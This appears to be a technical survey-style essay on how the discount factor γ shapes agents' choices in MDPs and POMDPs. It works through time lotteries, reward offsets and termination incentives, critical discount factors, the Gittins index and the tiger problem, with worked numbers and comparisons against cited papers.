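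For a risk-averse agent, it matters which reading of γ is correct. If γ reflects a real chance that the process ends, rewards keep their full size at every date, and Su and colleagues show that some stationary policy is optimal under the entropic measure as long as the optimal value is finite. If γ is part of the utility, the optimal policy generally has to depend on the date. Both papers assume that the agent can see the state. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023), a survey, lists work on the entropic measure in POMDPs going back to 1994.

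A small grid problem from Moghimi and colleagues shows how patience and risk aversion interact. The agent commits to one of six targets, of which target 6 is the farthest. Target 2 gives a reward of 70 or 0 with equal probability, target 4 gives 20 for certain, and target 6 gives 40 or 30. The table shows the best target for three levels of risk aversion under two discounting rules. The second rule, hyperbolic discounting, weights a reward at step $t$ by $1/(1+t)$.

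| Attitude to risk | Best target with γ = 0.8 | Best target with weight 1/(1+t) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 2 | 1 |
| β = 0.5 | 3 | 5 |
| β = 1.5 | 4 | 6 |

Switching to the hyperbolic rule makes the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer target and both risk-averse agents choose a farther one. Because the payoffs were chosen so that near targets are not always the safe ones, the example proves that the discounting rule and risk aversion can interact this way, but not that they commonly do.

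### Gambles on timing

An agent that maximises expected discounted return is neutral about risk in the size of a reward, but not about risk in its timing. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives at step 10 for certain is worth 0.9^10 ≈ 0.349. An even chance of receiving it at step 0 or step 20 has the same average delay but is worth

$$\tfrac12\left(0.9^{0}+0.9^{20}\right)\approx 0.561$$

The agent therefore prefers the gamble, and would need a certain reward at about step 5.5 to be indifferent. The reason is that $\gamma^t$ is a convex function of $t$: its second derivative, $(\ln\gamma)^2\gamma^t$, is always positive. The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, so arriving 10 steps early gains more than arriving 10 steps late loses. Jensen's inequality extends this to any random delay $D$:

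$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{D}]\ \ge\ \gamma^{\mathbb{E}[D]}$$

The two sides are equal only if the delay is certain.

Reading γ as a survival probability gives the same numbers. An agent that waits for step 10 collects the reward with probability 0.349. With the gamble, it collects the reward immediately half the time and otherwise survives to step 20 with probability 0.122. *An anticipated surprise-hazard framework for risky intertemporal choices* (2025) proves the preference for the gamble when the risk of ending is constant and the reward comes one step early or one step late. The effect is tiny with so small a spread. At γ = 0.9, an even chance of a reward at step 9 or step 11 is worth about 0.6% more than a certain reward at step 10.

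The preference becomes extreme when the spread is wide enough. An even chance of receiving the reward now or never is worth 0.5, so an agent with γ = 0.9 prefers it to receiving the reward for certain 7 or more steps from now.

The preference reverses for a penalty. A penalty of 1 at step 10 is worth −0.349 and the same gamble on its timing is worth −0.561, so the agent prefers the certain timing. The agent also dislikes uncertainty about how long a stream of rewards will last. Ten steps of reward 1 are worth 6.51, but an even chance of zero or twenty steps is worth 4.39.

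Economists call a gamble with a fixed prize and a random date a time lottery. DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Time lotteries and stochastic impatience*, tested the prediction that people prefer the riskier timing. In their experiment, which used real payments, almost all subjects violated it at least once. According to *Monotone additive statistics* (2021), only 2.9% of the subjects chose the riskier timing in all five questions, and 12.4% always chose the safer timing, so most were not consistently averse to timing risk either.

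This is evidence that expected discounted utility describes people poorly. It does not show that an agent with such a utility is making a mistake, but a designer who dislikes unpredictable delays should not expect γ to express that dislike. *Monotone additive statistics* describes other preferences that also do not depend on the date but need not favour timing gambles. For example, an agent could discount a prize by its average delay, which makes the lottery over steps 0 and 20 as good as getting the prize at step 10. Such an agent does not maximise the expected discounted sum.

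Theorists disagree about how much one has to give up to avoid the preference for timing gambles. DeJarnette and colleagues find that, in a very broad class of models, disliking these gambles conflicts with stochastic impatience. Stochastic impatience means that someone who must pair two prizes with two dates, and will receive one pair at random, prefers to put the larger prize on the earlier date. *Risk and Intertemporal Preferences over Time Lotteries* (2022) replies that the conflict is not fundamental, and gives conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility can have both attitudes.

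### Adding a constant to every reward

In an endless problem, adding $c$ to every reward adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the value of every policy, so the ranking stays the same. The same is true if the process ends at random with a fixed probability that the agent cannot influence. But if the agent can end the process, a policy that stops after $n$ steps gains only

$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

which depends on $n$. With γ = 0.9, an agent that earns 0.5 per step and can quit for nothing will carry on, because carrying on is worth 5. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, carrying on is worth −5 and the agent quits at once.

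Martin and colleagues prove two theorems for a version of AIXI that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, and the agent has some action with a value other than zero, it avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. The behaviour differs because, as they show, death is equivalent for an agent that maximises value to entering a state where the reward is always 0. Moving the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] lowers the reward for every step the agent is alive but leaves the reward after death at 0.

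Behaviour can change well before the rewards become negative. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, the safe action gives a reward of 1 and the dangerous action gives 2. Subtracting 0.6 from both leaves positive rewards of 0.4 and 1.4, but always taking the safe action is now worth 0.40 and always taking the dangerous one is worth 0.47. The dangerous policy becomes the better one once the designer subtracts more than 0.5.

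Wyeth and Hutter also question whether the zero is always appropriate. Some of the models AIXI considers stop making predictions after a finite history. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as a chance of death, but it could equally represent ignorance about what comes next. Anyone who uses a general utility function has to choose an interpretation and, if they choose death, assign a utility to histories that end.

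For a constant reward $r$ per step and an ending worth $V_T$, a simple rule says whether the agent wants to stop. In a deterministic problem, ending after $n$ steps is worth

$$\frac{r}{1-\gamma}+\gamma^n\left(V_T-\frac{r}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

An optimal agent ends the episode as soon as possible if the value of the terminal state, $V_T$, exceeds $r/(1-\gamma)$, the value of continuing forever with reward $r$ per step, and delays ending it if $V_T$ is smaller. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 per step, the agent will avoid its goal unless reaching it is worth more than 10. *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) recommends tuning the value of the terminal state, and lowering it when rewards are positive and the agent should stay away from that state.

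A designer who adds a constant $c$ to every reward must also add $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the value of the ending to keep behaviour unchanged. This is a special case of potential-based shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where Φ is any bounded function of the state. In an endless problem, the discounted additions cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. If the process can end, a term for the final state also remains. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard remedy of setting Φ to zero in every terminal state.

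The constant can also enter by accident when a designer learns rewards from people's preferences. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines a learned function that fits a set of preferences equally well whatever constant is added to it. If an agent uses this function as its reward in tasks of varying length, the arbitrary constant can determine whether the agent tries to finish. One solution is to treat each finished task as continuing for ever with a reward of 0, and to include those extra steps in the training data. In the paper's experiments, this brought the highest learned value in each state closer to 0.

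## When the best action changes from the near reward to the distant one

When an agent can see the state and knows the effects of its actions, it has nothing to learn, and a change in γ alone can move it from a near reward to a distant one. In the simplest case, the agent chooses between a reward r now and a larger reward R after k steps. It can have only one of them, and the choice affects nothing else. The later reward is worth γ^k R now, so waiting is better if γ^k R > r, which means

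$$\gamma > \left(\frac{r}{R}\right)^{1/k}$$

The critical discount factor is the value of γ at which the best action changes. If an agent must choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after five steps, the critical value is (1/2)^(1/5), or about 0.871. An agent with γ = 0.9 values the later reward at 1.18 and waits, while an agent with γ = 0.85 values it at 0.89 and takes the immediate reward.

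| Delay of the later reward | Twice as large | 10 times as large | 100 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| 5 steps | 0.871 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| 10 steps | 0.933 | 0.794 | 0.631 |
| 50 steps | 0.986 | 0.955 | 0.912 |

For a given delay, the critical γ depends only on the ratio of the two rewards, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. When the later reward is twice as large as the earlier one, the critical γ is the one whose half-life equals the delay. At a fixed γ, each further doubling of the later reward makes it worth waiting one more half-life.

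In the bottom row, an agent with γ just above 0.912 waits 50 steps for a reward 100 times as large, although its effective horizon is only about 11 steps.

If the later reward is uncertain, R is its expected value. A 50% chance of a reward of 4 therefore has the same critical discount factor as a guaranteed reward of 2, if both would arrive after five steps.

### Paying once for a lasting gain

Suppose an agent can pay a cost c now and then receive an extra reward g on every later step, starting with the next one. The gains are worth γg + γ²g + …, or γg/(1−γ), so the payment is worthwhile if

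$$\frac{\gamma g}{1-\gamma} > c, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \gamma > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

For an immediate loss of 10 and a gain of 1 on every later step, the critical value of γ is 10/11, or about 0.909. The gains are worth 9 at γ = 0.9, so the agent refuses the loss, but they are worth 19 at γ = 0.95, so it accepts.

Rearranging the condition gives 1/(1−γ) > 1 + c/g. The ratio c/g is the payback time, the number of steps before the undiscounted gains cover the cost. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), must therefore exceed the payback time by more than one step, so in this example it must be longer than 11 steps. This is one of the few questions about an agent's choices that can be answered exactly using the effective horizon.

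The agent also has no reason to delay the payment. Waiting one step postpones the cost and all the gains together, which multiplies their net value by γ. The agent therefore does best to pay now if the net value is positive and never to pay if it is negative.

The critical value rises if the gains start later or eventually stop. If the first gain arrives at step 10 instead of step 1, the agent needs a γ above 0.944. If the gains start at once but last only 20 steps, it needs a γ above 0.928. If they last only 10 steps, the undiscounted gains equal the cost, so no γ below 1 is high enough.

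### A reachable goal that the agent never reaches

The same calculation can keep an agent away from the goal its designer wanted it to reach. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six cells in a line, numbered 0 to 5. The agent starts in cell 0, and the goal is cell 5, where it can stop with no further penalty. Each move takes the agent one cell left or right and carries a penalty of one more than the number of the cell it starts from. If the agent tries to move left from cell 0, it stays there and receives a penalty of 1.

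Without discounting, walking straight to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, while staying in cell 0 costs 1 on every step forever, so its total cost is infinite. With discounting, staying in cell 0 costs only 1/(1−γ) in total.

| γ | Discounted cost of walking to the goal | Discounted cost of staying in cell 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8.6 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 11.4 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 13.1 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 14.6 | 100 |

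When γ is below about 0.916, staying gives a higher discounted return than going to the goal, so the agent never sets out. This policy is optimal for the objective it was given. The agent isn't procrastinating like Hutter's agent with a moving cutoff, which always planned to act in the next cycle, because it never plans to reach the goal.

Compared with staying, walking to the goal gives a reward that is lower by 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the first five steps and higher by 1 on every step after that. An agent that starts nearer the goal gives up less reward before the gain begins. With γ = 0.9, walking to the goal is optimal from cell 2 onwards, but an agent in cell 1 does better by going back to cell 0.

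If every move cost the same, the agent would always reach the goal, whatever its γ, because arriving would save money and nothing on the way would cost extra. The example depends on moves near the goal costing more than moves far from it.

Georgiev and colleagues also prove that, for any problem with both a route to the goal and a way to go in circles, some choice of costs and discount factor makes it optimal to circle forever. They conclude that discounting is dangerous in robotics, where costs stand for real quantities such as time and energy, and recommend adding up the undiscounted costs until the robot stops.

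They consider the reply that a designer could simply choose γ with care, and reject it because they regard picking a γ close to 1 as a heuristic. For a problem with a known route, though, it is easy to say how close is close enough. Let L be the undiscounted cost of some route to the goal, and let m be the smallest cost of any move. The discounted cost of the route is at most L, and never arriving costs at least m/(1−γ). The agent is therefore sure to reach the goal if

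$$\gamma > 1-\frac{m}{L}$$

In the example this gives 14/15, or about 0.933, slightly above the exact value of 0.916. But the designer needs to know the cost of a route first, and finding a route is usually the reason for running a planner. If the task has an end and the undiscounted cost is what matters, leaving out γ avoids the problem.

### Choices that come round again

In many problems the agent faces the same choice repeatedly, and taking one option leaves less time for the others. In an example from Schneckenreither and Moser's *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, a robot can make either of two round trips. The trip to the printer takes 5 steps and ends with a reward of 5. The trip to collect the mail takes 10 steps and ends with a reward of 20. After either trip, the robot chooses again.

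The formula for a single choice would compare 5 with 20 five steps later and give a critical γ of (1/4)^(1/5), or about 0.758. But the robot can fit in two printer trips while it makes one mail trip. The second printer trip ends at the same moment as the mail trip, so the mail trip's advantage at that moment is 15, not 20. The robot should collect the mail if 15γ^5 > 5, which gives

$$\gamma > 3^{-1/5} \approx 0.803$$

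Schneckenreither and Moser give this value and correct an earlier claim by Mahadevan, who had put the threshold at 0.75.

Just below the threshold, the two policies have almost the same discounted value but very different long-run average rewards. With γ = 0.8, printing for ever is worth 3.05 and collecting mail for ever is worth 3.01. By choosing the printer, the agent gains about 1% in discounted value but earns an average of 1 per step instead of 2.

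In *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning Near-Blackwell-Optimal Policies for Real-World Applications*, Schneckenreither (2020) uses the example to argue against treating γ as a way to balance short-term and long-term reward. He argues that the aim in almost all decision problems is to collect as much reward as possible over a long time, so the freedom to choose a shorter horizon is a disadvantage. This is a good argument for a business that will run the same robot for years, but it would be a bad one if the robot had a 20% chance of breaking down for good after every step. A γ of 0.8 would then describe a real risk, and the printer trips would earn more on average before the breakdown.

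Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested a similar choice on a planning agent. Their agent, AIμ, is a version of AIXI that knows the true environment, so differences in its behaviour come only from the discounting and the planning method. It sees the state at every step and has two actions. One returns it to the start and gives an immediate reward of 4. The other moves it one step along a path and gives no reward until the sixth such move in a row, which gives 1,000.

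They varied γ from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1 and ran the agent for 200 steps. With γ at 0.4 or below, it took the small reward every time and collected 792 in total. With γ at 0.6 or above, it followed the path every time and collected 33,000, which is 33 of the large rewards. At γ = 0.5 it switched between the two policies. (The agent could run with γ = 1 because its planner looked only 10 steps ahead, which kept the totals finite.)

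Lamont and colleagues attribute the erratic behaviour to the planning method, Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of an action by simulating a sample of possible futures, here 10,000. They suggest that the two policies have nearly the same discounted value at γ = 0.5, so small errors in these estimates could tip the choice either way.

The exact values do not support the second part of this explanation. Following the path means giving up six small rewards for one large reward on the sixth move, so it is better if

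$$1000\,\gamma^5 > 4\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\gamma^4+\gamma^5)$$

Following the path is better than taking the small reward for every γ above about 0.36. At γ = 0.5, following the path forever is worth about 32 and taking the small reward forever is worth 8. At γ = 0.4 the values are 10.3 and 6.7, so the agent should still have followed the path, but it consistently took the small reward. The limit of 10 steps does not explain the mistake, since the whole comparison takes place within the first six steps.

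Search errors are still the probable cause, but they must have been large and mostly in one direction. A simulated future reaches the reward of 1,000 only if it contains six correct moves in a row, and the search averages such futures with others that turn back early, which would make the path look worse than it is. The experiment confirms that raising γ moves the agent from the near reward to the distant one, but this planner switched at a γ well above the problem's critical discount factor.

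The critical value of γ also depends on the agent's position. With γ = 0.3, taking the small reward is optimal at the start. One step along the path, the large reward is only five moves away and has a discounted value of 8.1, while five small rewards are worth 5.7, so an agent that starts there should continue to the large reward.

### When more patience reverses the choice twice

In each example so far, the agent takes one option below a critical value of γ and the other option above it. But raising γ does not always move the choice in one direction. Suppose option A pays 2 now and 9 at step 2, and option B pays 9 at step 1. A is better if

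$$2 - 9\gamma + 9\gamma^2 > 0$$

The left-hand side is zero at γ = 1/3 and γ = 2/3 and negative in between. A is therefore best when γ is below 1/3 or above 2/3, and B is best when γ is between those values.

| γ | Value of A | Value of B | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.36 | 1.80 | A |
| 0.5 | 4.25 | 4.50 | B |
| 0.9 | 9.29 | 8.10 | A |

The impatient agent chooses A for the immediate reward of 2. The patient agent also chooses A, but because its total is larger, 11 against 9, and waiting longer for the 9 barely reduces its value. The agent in the middle chooses the other option because getting the 9 one step earlier is worth more to it than the 2.

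The same thing can happen when a small reward lies slightly off the route to a large one. Suppose an agent can go straight to a reward of 20 and arrive at step 5, or first pick up a reward of 1 now and reach the 20 at step 7. It should go straight to the large reward if γ is between about 0.60 and 0.97. Below that range it should pick up the small reward first because that reward is near, and above the range it should do so because the detour barely reduces the discounted value of the large reward.

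*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives one example of each kind. In both, the agent stands at a fork, and the left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately. In the "trap-jackpot fork", the right branch gives a reward of 200 at step 4. In the "hazard fork", the right branch gives no reward at first, then 50, then −50.

| γ | Left branch, both forks | Right branch, trap-jackpot | Right branch, hazard |
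|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.32 | 8.0 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 5.12 | 12.0 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12.50 | 12.5 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 48.02 | 10.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 131.22 | 4.5 |

The trap-jackpot fork is a choice between one reward now and one later, so it has a single critical value, (10/200)^(1/4), or about 0.473. Samiei and colleagues put the switch at 0.5, but the right branch is already better at that value. In the hazard fork, the right branch is best only for γ between about 0.276 and 0.724. Below this range, the agent gives too little weight to the reward of 50, and above it, the agent gives nearly as much weight to the loss that follows as to the gain.

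Subtracting one option's rewards from the other's at each step gives a sequence of differences. By Descartes' rule of signs, the number of critical values is at most the number of times this sequence changes sign. In the trap-jackpot fork, right minus left is −10 at step 0 and +200 at step 4. The sign changes once, so there is at most one critical value. In the hazard fork, the differences are −10, +50 and −50, so the sign changes twice and there are at most two. An investment whose costs all come before its gains has at most one critical value, and raising γ past it always favours the investment. Clean-up costs at the end, as with a mine or a power station, can add a second.

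Finding that a policy is optimal at two discount factors therefore doesn't show that it is optimal between them. In the hazard fork, the same policy is optimal at γ = 0.2 and at γ = 0.9 but not at 0.5. With finitely many states and actions, the optimal policies can change at only finitely many values of γ, a known result that *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) restates.

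Quah and Strulovici (2013), in *Discounting, Values, and Decisions*, study how discount rates affect when an agent stops, and note that in some problems "a more patient agent stops earlier". This happens, for example, with a contract that pays 5 now and costs 10 on the next step, if the agent cannot leave it halfway. The contract is worth 1 to an agent with γ = 0.4, who continues, but −1 to a more patient agent with γ = 0.6, who stops at once.

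This cannot happen in a deterministic problem if the agent can quit at any step and quitting is worth zero. Suppose that, for some γ, the best plan is to continue for n steps and then quit. From every step before n, the rest of the plan must be worth at least zero, or it would be better to quit there. A higher γ increases the weight of each step relative to the one before it, which shifts weight towards the later parts of the plan, each of which was worth at least zero. The plan therefore remains at least as good as quitting, so the more patient agent has no reason to quit before step n. Quah and Strulovici prove theorems about stopping for a much wider class of problems, including some in which the agent learns as it goes. The argument fails for the two-step contract because the second step is worth −10 and the agent cannot skip it.

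## How patience changes what an agent pays to learn

An agent that cannot see the state has another reason to give up immediate reward, because doing so can help it learn what the state is. In a POMDP, an observation has value only if it leads the agent to a better action later, so γ discounts that value like any other delayed reward.

The Bellman equation shows what an observation is worth. Let $\bar b^a$ be the agent's belief after taking action $a$ but before looking at the result. Looking is then worth

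$$\gamma\Big[\sum_o P(o\mid b,a)\,V^*(b^a_o)\;-\;V^*(\bar b^a)\Big]$$

The sum is the average value of the next belief if the agent sees the observation. The term after it is the value if the agent misses this observation but receives all later ones. The difference is never negative, because an agent can always ignore what it has seen. It is zero if the agent would follow the same plan whatever it saw. Kaelbling and colleagues describe the same fact geometrically: $V^*$ is a convex function of the belief, so an uncertain agent tends to earn less than one that is nearly sure of the state. Observing is worthwhile only if the difference exceeds the reward the agent gives up to observe.

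An agent may have to give up some immediate reward to choose a more informative action. With γ = 0, future reward has no weight, so the agent gives up no immediate reward to learn, though it still updates its belief.

### An option worth trying once

Suppose a safe option pays s on every step, with s between 0 and 1. An untried option pays 1 on every step with probability p, and otherwise pays 0 on every step. One trial settles which kind it is. If it pays 1, the agent stays with it, and if it pays 0, the agent goes back to the safe option for good. Trying is at least as good as never trying if

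$$\frac{p}{1-\gamma}+(1-p)\,\frac{\gamma s}{1-\gamma}\;\ge\;\frac{s}{1-\gamma}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad s\le\frac{p}{1-(1-p)\gamma}$$

The table gives the highest safe payment, s, that an agent will give up when p = 0.5. The last column, s − p, is the largest expected loss the agent will accept on the first step in order to learn.

| γ | Highest s at which trying is optimal | Most it will pay to learn |
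|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 0.9 | 0.909 | 0.409 |
| 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.490 |

The agent with γ = 0 tries the uncertain option only when its expected reward is at least as high as the safe option's, while the agent with γ = 0.99 tries it unless the safe option is almost as good as the best possible outcome.

This is the payment for a lasting gain from the previous section, with the gain now uncertain. The expected cost is c = s − p, and the expected gain on each later step is g = p(1−s), since the agent profits only if the option turns out well. Putting these into c/(c+g) gives the critical discount factor

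$$\gamma = \frac{s-p}{s(1-p)}$$

For s = 0.8 and p = 0.5, the critical discount factor is 0.75. With the same s, it rises to 0.972 if p is 0.1 and 0.9975 if p is 0.01, so an agent must be much more patient to try an option that is unlikely to succeed. In the last case, a single trial is worthwhile only if the agent's effective horizon is at least about 400 steps.

### When one trial does not settle the matter

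Most payoffs are noisy. If a new medicine cures one patient, it may still be worse than the old one, so the agent has to decide after every trial whether to go on. The Gittins index, named after the statistician John Gittins, reduces this decision to one number. It is the safe payment per step that would make the agent indifferent between trying the uncertain option, with the freedom to switch to the safe one at any time, and taking the safe payment from the start. An equivalent definition is

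$$G=\max_{\tau\ge 1}\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t r_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t\right]}$$

where τ is the step at which the agent stops, chosen by any rule that uses only what it has seen so far. The index is the best ratio of discounted reward to discounted time that the option offers. In the try-once example the best rule is to stop after a first payment of 0. The ratio is then p/(1−γ) divided by p/(1−γ) + (1−p), which simplifies to the threshold p/(1−(1−p)γ) found above.

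Gittins proved that an agent with several such options does best to choose the one with the highest index at every step. For this result to hold, the options must be independent, the agent must use one at a time, an option must not change while unused, and the discount factor must be constant.

A standard example is an option that gives a reward of 1 or 0 on each step, with an unknown but fixed chance of success. The agent at first considers every chance between 0 and 1 equally likely (a uniform prior), so the expected reward on each step is 0.5. No simple formula gives the index, but a computer can find it by working backwards from a distant step.

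| γ | Gittins index before any trial | Excess over the expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.559 | 0.059 |
| 0.9 | 0.703 | 0.203 |
| 0.95 | 0.761 | 0.261 |
| 0.99 | 0.870 | 0.370 |

The excess is smaller than in the try-once example at every γ above 0, because each trial reveals less and even a good option may succeed only 70% or 80% of the time.

The index also falls as the agent learns. With γ = 0.9, one failure lowers it from 0.703 to 0.500. After one success and one failure, the expected reward is 0.5 again, but the index is only 0.635 because there is less left to learn. An agent with a safe payment of 0.65 would therefore try the option but leave if either of its first two tries failed.

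The index rises with γ for the same reason that a more patient agent does not quit earlier when it can leave at any step for a reward of zero. Subtracting the safe reward from every reward makes switching to the safe option worth zero. A trial that was worthwhile at a lower γ is then still worthwhile at a higher one, so the safe reward needed to make the agent switch cannot fall.

This argument assumes that changing γ does not separately change the value of the alternative relative to the trial. If it does, a more patient agent may give up less reward for information. Suppose that on its next step an agent must choose between a box, which is equally likely to hold a reward of 20 or nothing, and a long route that yields a reward of 100 ten steps later. The agent can give up some reward now to learn what is in the box.

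| γ | Value of the long route when the agent chooses | Most the agent will pay to learn about the box |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 10.7 | 3.7 |
| 0.9 | 34.9 | 0 |

With γ = 0.5, the agent opens the box unless it learns that the box is empty, in which case it takes the long route. That route is worth so little at this discount factor that finding out is worth almost nothing. With γ = 0.8, the long route is a valuable alternative to an empty box, so the agent will give up much more reward to find out whether the box is empty. With γ = 0.9, the agent takes the long route even if the box is full, so finding out would not change its choice.

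### The tiger problem

Myopic agents sometimes investigate, although the examples so far support the common rule of thumb that they don't. The best-known small POMDP, from *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994), is a counterexample to that rule. An agent stands in front of two doors, with a tiger behind one and a large reward behind the other. It can open either door or listen, which gives an unreliable hint about where the tiger is. After the agent opens a door, the problem starts again with the tiger placed at random.

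In the version that Kaelbling and colleagues solve, the right door pays 10, the tiger's door pays −100, and listening pays −1. The agent hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. An agent that gives probability q to the tiger being on the left expects to earn

$$10q-100(1-q)=110q-100$$

by opening the right-hand door. This exceeds −1 only if q is above 0.9. An agent that cares only about the present step therefore listens whenever its belief is between 0.1 and 0.9.

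Opposite hints cancel, so the belief depends only on the lead, which is the number of times the agent has heard the tiger on one side minus the number of times on the other. With a lead of n, the odds that the tiger is on that side are (0.85/0.15)^n to 1.

| Lead | Opening now, 85% reliable | Opening now, 65% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −45.0 | −45.0 |
| 1 | −6.5 | −28.5 |
| 2 | 6.7 | −14.7 |
| 3 | 9.4 | −4.9 |
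| 4 | 9.9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 10.0 | 7.4 |

With 85% reliability, the γ = 0 agent listens until one side has been reported two more times than the other, then opens the door on the side with fewer reports. It gives no weight to the information it gains by listening. It listens because the reward of −1 is higher than the expected immediate reward of opening either door.

Patience does not change this policy. Solving the Bellman equation gives a lead of two hints at γ = 0, 0.75 and 0.95, and in the limit as γ approaches 1. A third net hint would raise the expected reward for opening from 6.7 to 9.4, but getting it reduces reward by at least 1 and postpones the reward for opening and every later round. If the problem ended when a door opened, there would be no later rounds to postpone, and an agent with γ above about 0.90 would wait for a lead of three.

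Kaelbling and colleagues show that an agent with no discounting and exactly two steps left can do no better than to listen first, however sure it is of where the tiger is. If it opened a door first, the tiger would move and the agent would spend its last step listening. It listens once either way, so it does better to listen before it opens a door.

Patience starts to matter when hearing is less reliable. At 65% reliability, the γ = 0 agent opens a door at a lead of four, the smallest lead at which the expected reward for opening is higher than the −1 for listening. More patient agents wait longer before opening a door.

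| γ | Lead at which it opens a door | Chance of avoiding the tiger | Average number of listens |
|---|---|---|---|
| below about 0.58 | 4 | 92.2% | 11.3 |
| about 0.58 to 0.94 | 5 | 95.7% | 15.2 |
| above about 0.94 | 6 | 97.6% | 19.0 |

Even here the effect is modest. The agent already does most of its listening at γ = 0, and raising γ across the whole range adds fewer than eight listens per round.

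Kaelbling and colleagues report a lead of five for this version but do not give the discount factor they used for the tiger problem. *POMDP Example Domains*, Cassandra's archive of problem files, lists 0.75 for the 1994 tiger problem and 0.95 for a later variant. Of the two, only a γ of 0.75 gives the reported lead of five, since 0.95 gives six.

The calculation's convergence also points to a discount factor near 0.75. For the 85% version, Kaelbling and colleagues could detect no further change in the values after 105 rounds of value iteration. The remaining change shrinks roughly in proportion to γ^t, which after 105 rounds is below 10^−13 for γ = 0.75 but still about 0.005 for γ = 0.95. The paper probably used 0.75, though nearby values would also give a lead of five.

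### When the myopic agent stops listening

The γ = 0 agent listens only because its other actions are worse, so a small change to the payoffs can stop it from listening. If it can also do nothing, for a reward of 0, it will do nothing forever. When listening is 85% reliable, it becomes worthwhile only if γ exceeds about 0.56.

With 65% reliability, no discount factor makes listening worthwhile. An agent that waits for a lead of six gains 7.4 on average when it opens a door, but the 19 listens it needs on average to get there lose more reward than that. In the original problem, the agent accepted this loss because its only alternatives were to guess or to keep listening. Patience gives more weight to the reward that information brings later, but this isn't enough when gathering the information loses more reward than it brings.

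Reducing the penalty for opening the tiger's door has a similar effect. Cassandra and colleagues found that as they reduced it, the best strategy listened only once before choosing, and eventually not at all. For the γ = 0 agent, guessing beats listening once the penalty is below 12. With a penalty of 10, a guess earns 0 on average, so this agent opens a door at random on every step. If listening is 85% reliable, listening once and then opening the door more likely to be safe earns −1 now and an average of 7 on the next step, so any agent with γ above 1/7 listens first.

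A patient agent may also decline an informative action because one with a smaller penalty provides enough information. In *Crying Baby*, an online worked example, a caregiver cannot see whether a baby is hungry. Each step on which the baby is hungry carries a penalty of 10, feeding adds 5, and singing adds 0.5. A baby that is not hungry never cries when the caregiver sings, but cries 10% of the time when ignored, so singing makes crying a more reliable sign of hunger. At γ = 0.9, the optimal policy never includes singing, whatever the caregiver believes, as ignoring the baby already provides some evidence without an added penalty. Singing is optimal in some versions with a fixed number of steps.

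So to infer an agent's patience from its readiness to investigate, an observer would also have to know what else the agent could have done and what it would have had to give up to do it.

### One-step rules for patient agents

A low γ conflicts most with gathering information when an agent controls only how it observes, a setting that *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* calls controlled sensing. For example, a radar can switch between modes of measurement but cannot influence the aircraft it tracks. An accurate sensor usually has a higher cost than a noisy one. An agent with γ = 0 always chooses the sensor with the lowest cost if it can influence no other immediate costs. If one sensor has a lower cost and is also more informative, agents with any γ can choose it without a trade-off.

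Computing the best choice exactly is usually too hard, so it helps to know when a one-step rule is enough. Krishnamurthy and Pareek (2014), in *Myopic Bounds for Optimal Policy of POMDPs*, construct two such rules. They number the actions and prove that, under certain conditions, the optimal action is never above one rule's choice or below the other's. Wherever the two rules agree, they give the optimal action without any search.

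These rules are myopic in an unusual sense. Each picks the action with the lowest expected one-step cost, but only after Krishnamurthy and Pareek have changed the costs to

$$\bar c(s,a)=c(s,a)+g(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,g(s')$$

where g is a number attached to each state. This is potential-based shaping again, which leaves the optimal policy of an endless problem unchanged. The new cost already contains γ and a rough allowance for where the action leads, so the rule is quite different from an agent with γ = 0.

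Krishnamurthy and Pareek tested the rules at six discount factors. Their sensor problem has three hidden states, and the agent either takes a noisy reading immediately or waits one time unit and uses a better sensor. The other two problems have more states, and one has eight actions. Each table entry gives the share of possible beliefs at which the two rules agree.

| γ | Sensor problem, 3 states | 10 states, 2 actions | 8 states, 8 actions |
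|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 95.3% | 64.3% | 61.4% |
| 0.5 | 94.2% | 55.3% | 56.2% |
| 0.6 | 92.4% | 47.0% | 47.8% |
| 0.7 | 90.2% | 39.9% | 40.7% |
| 0.8 | 87.4% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
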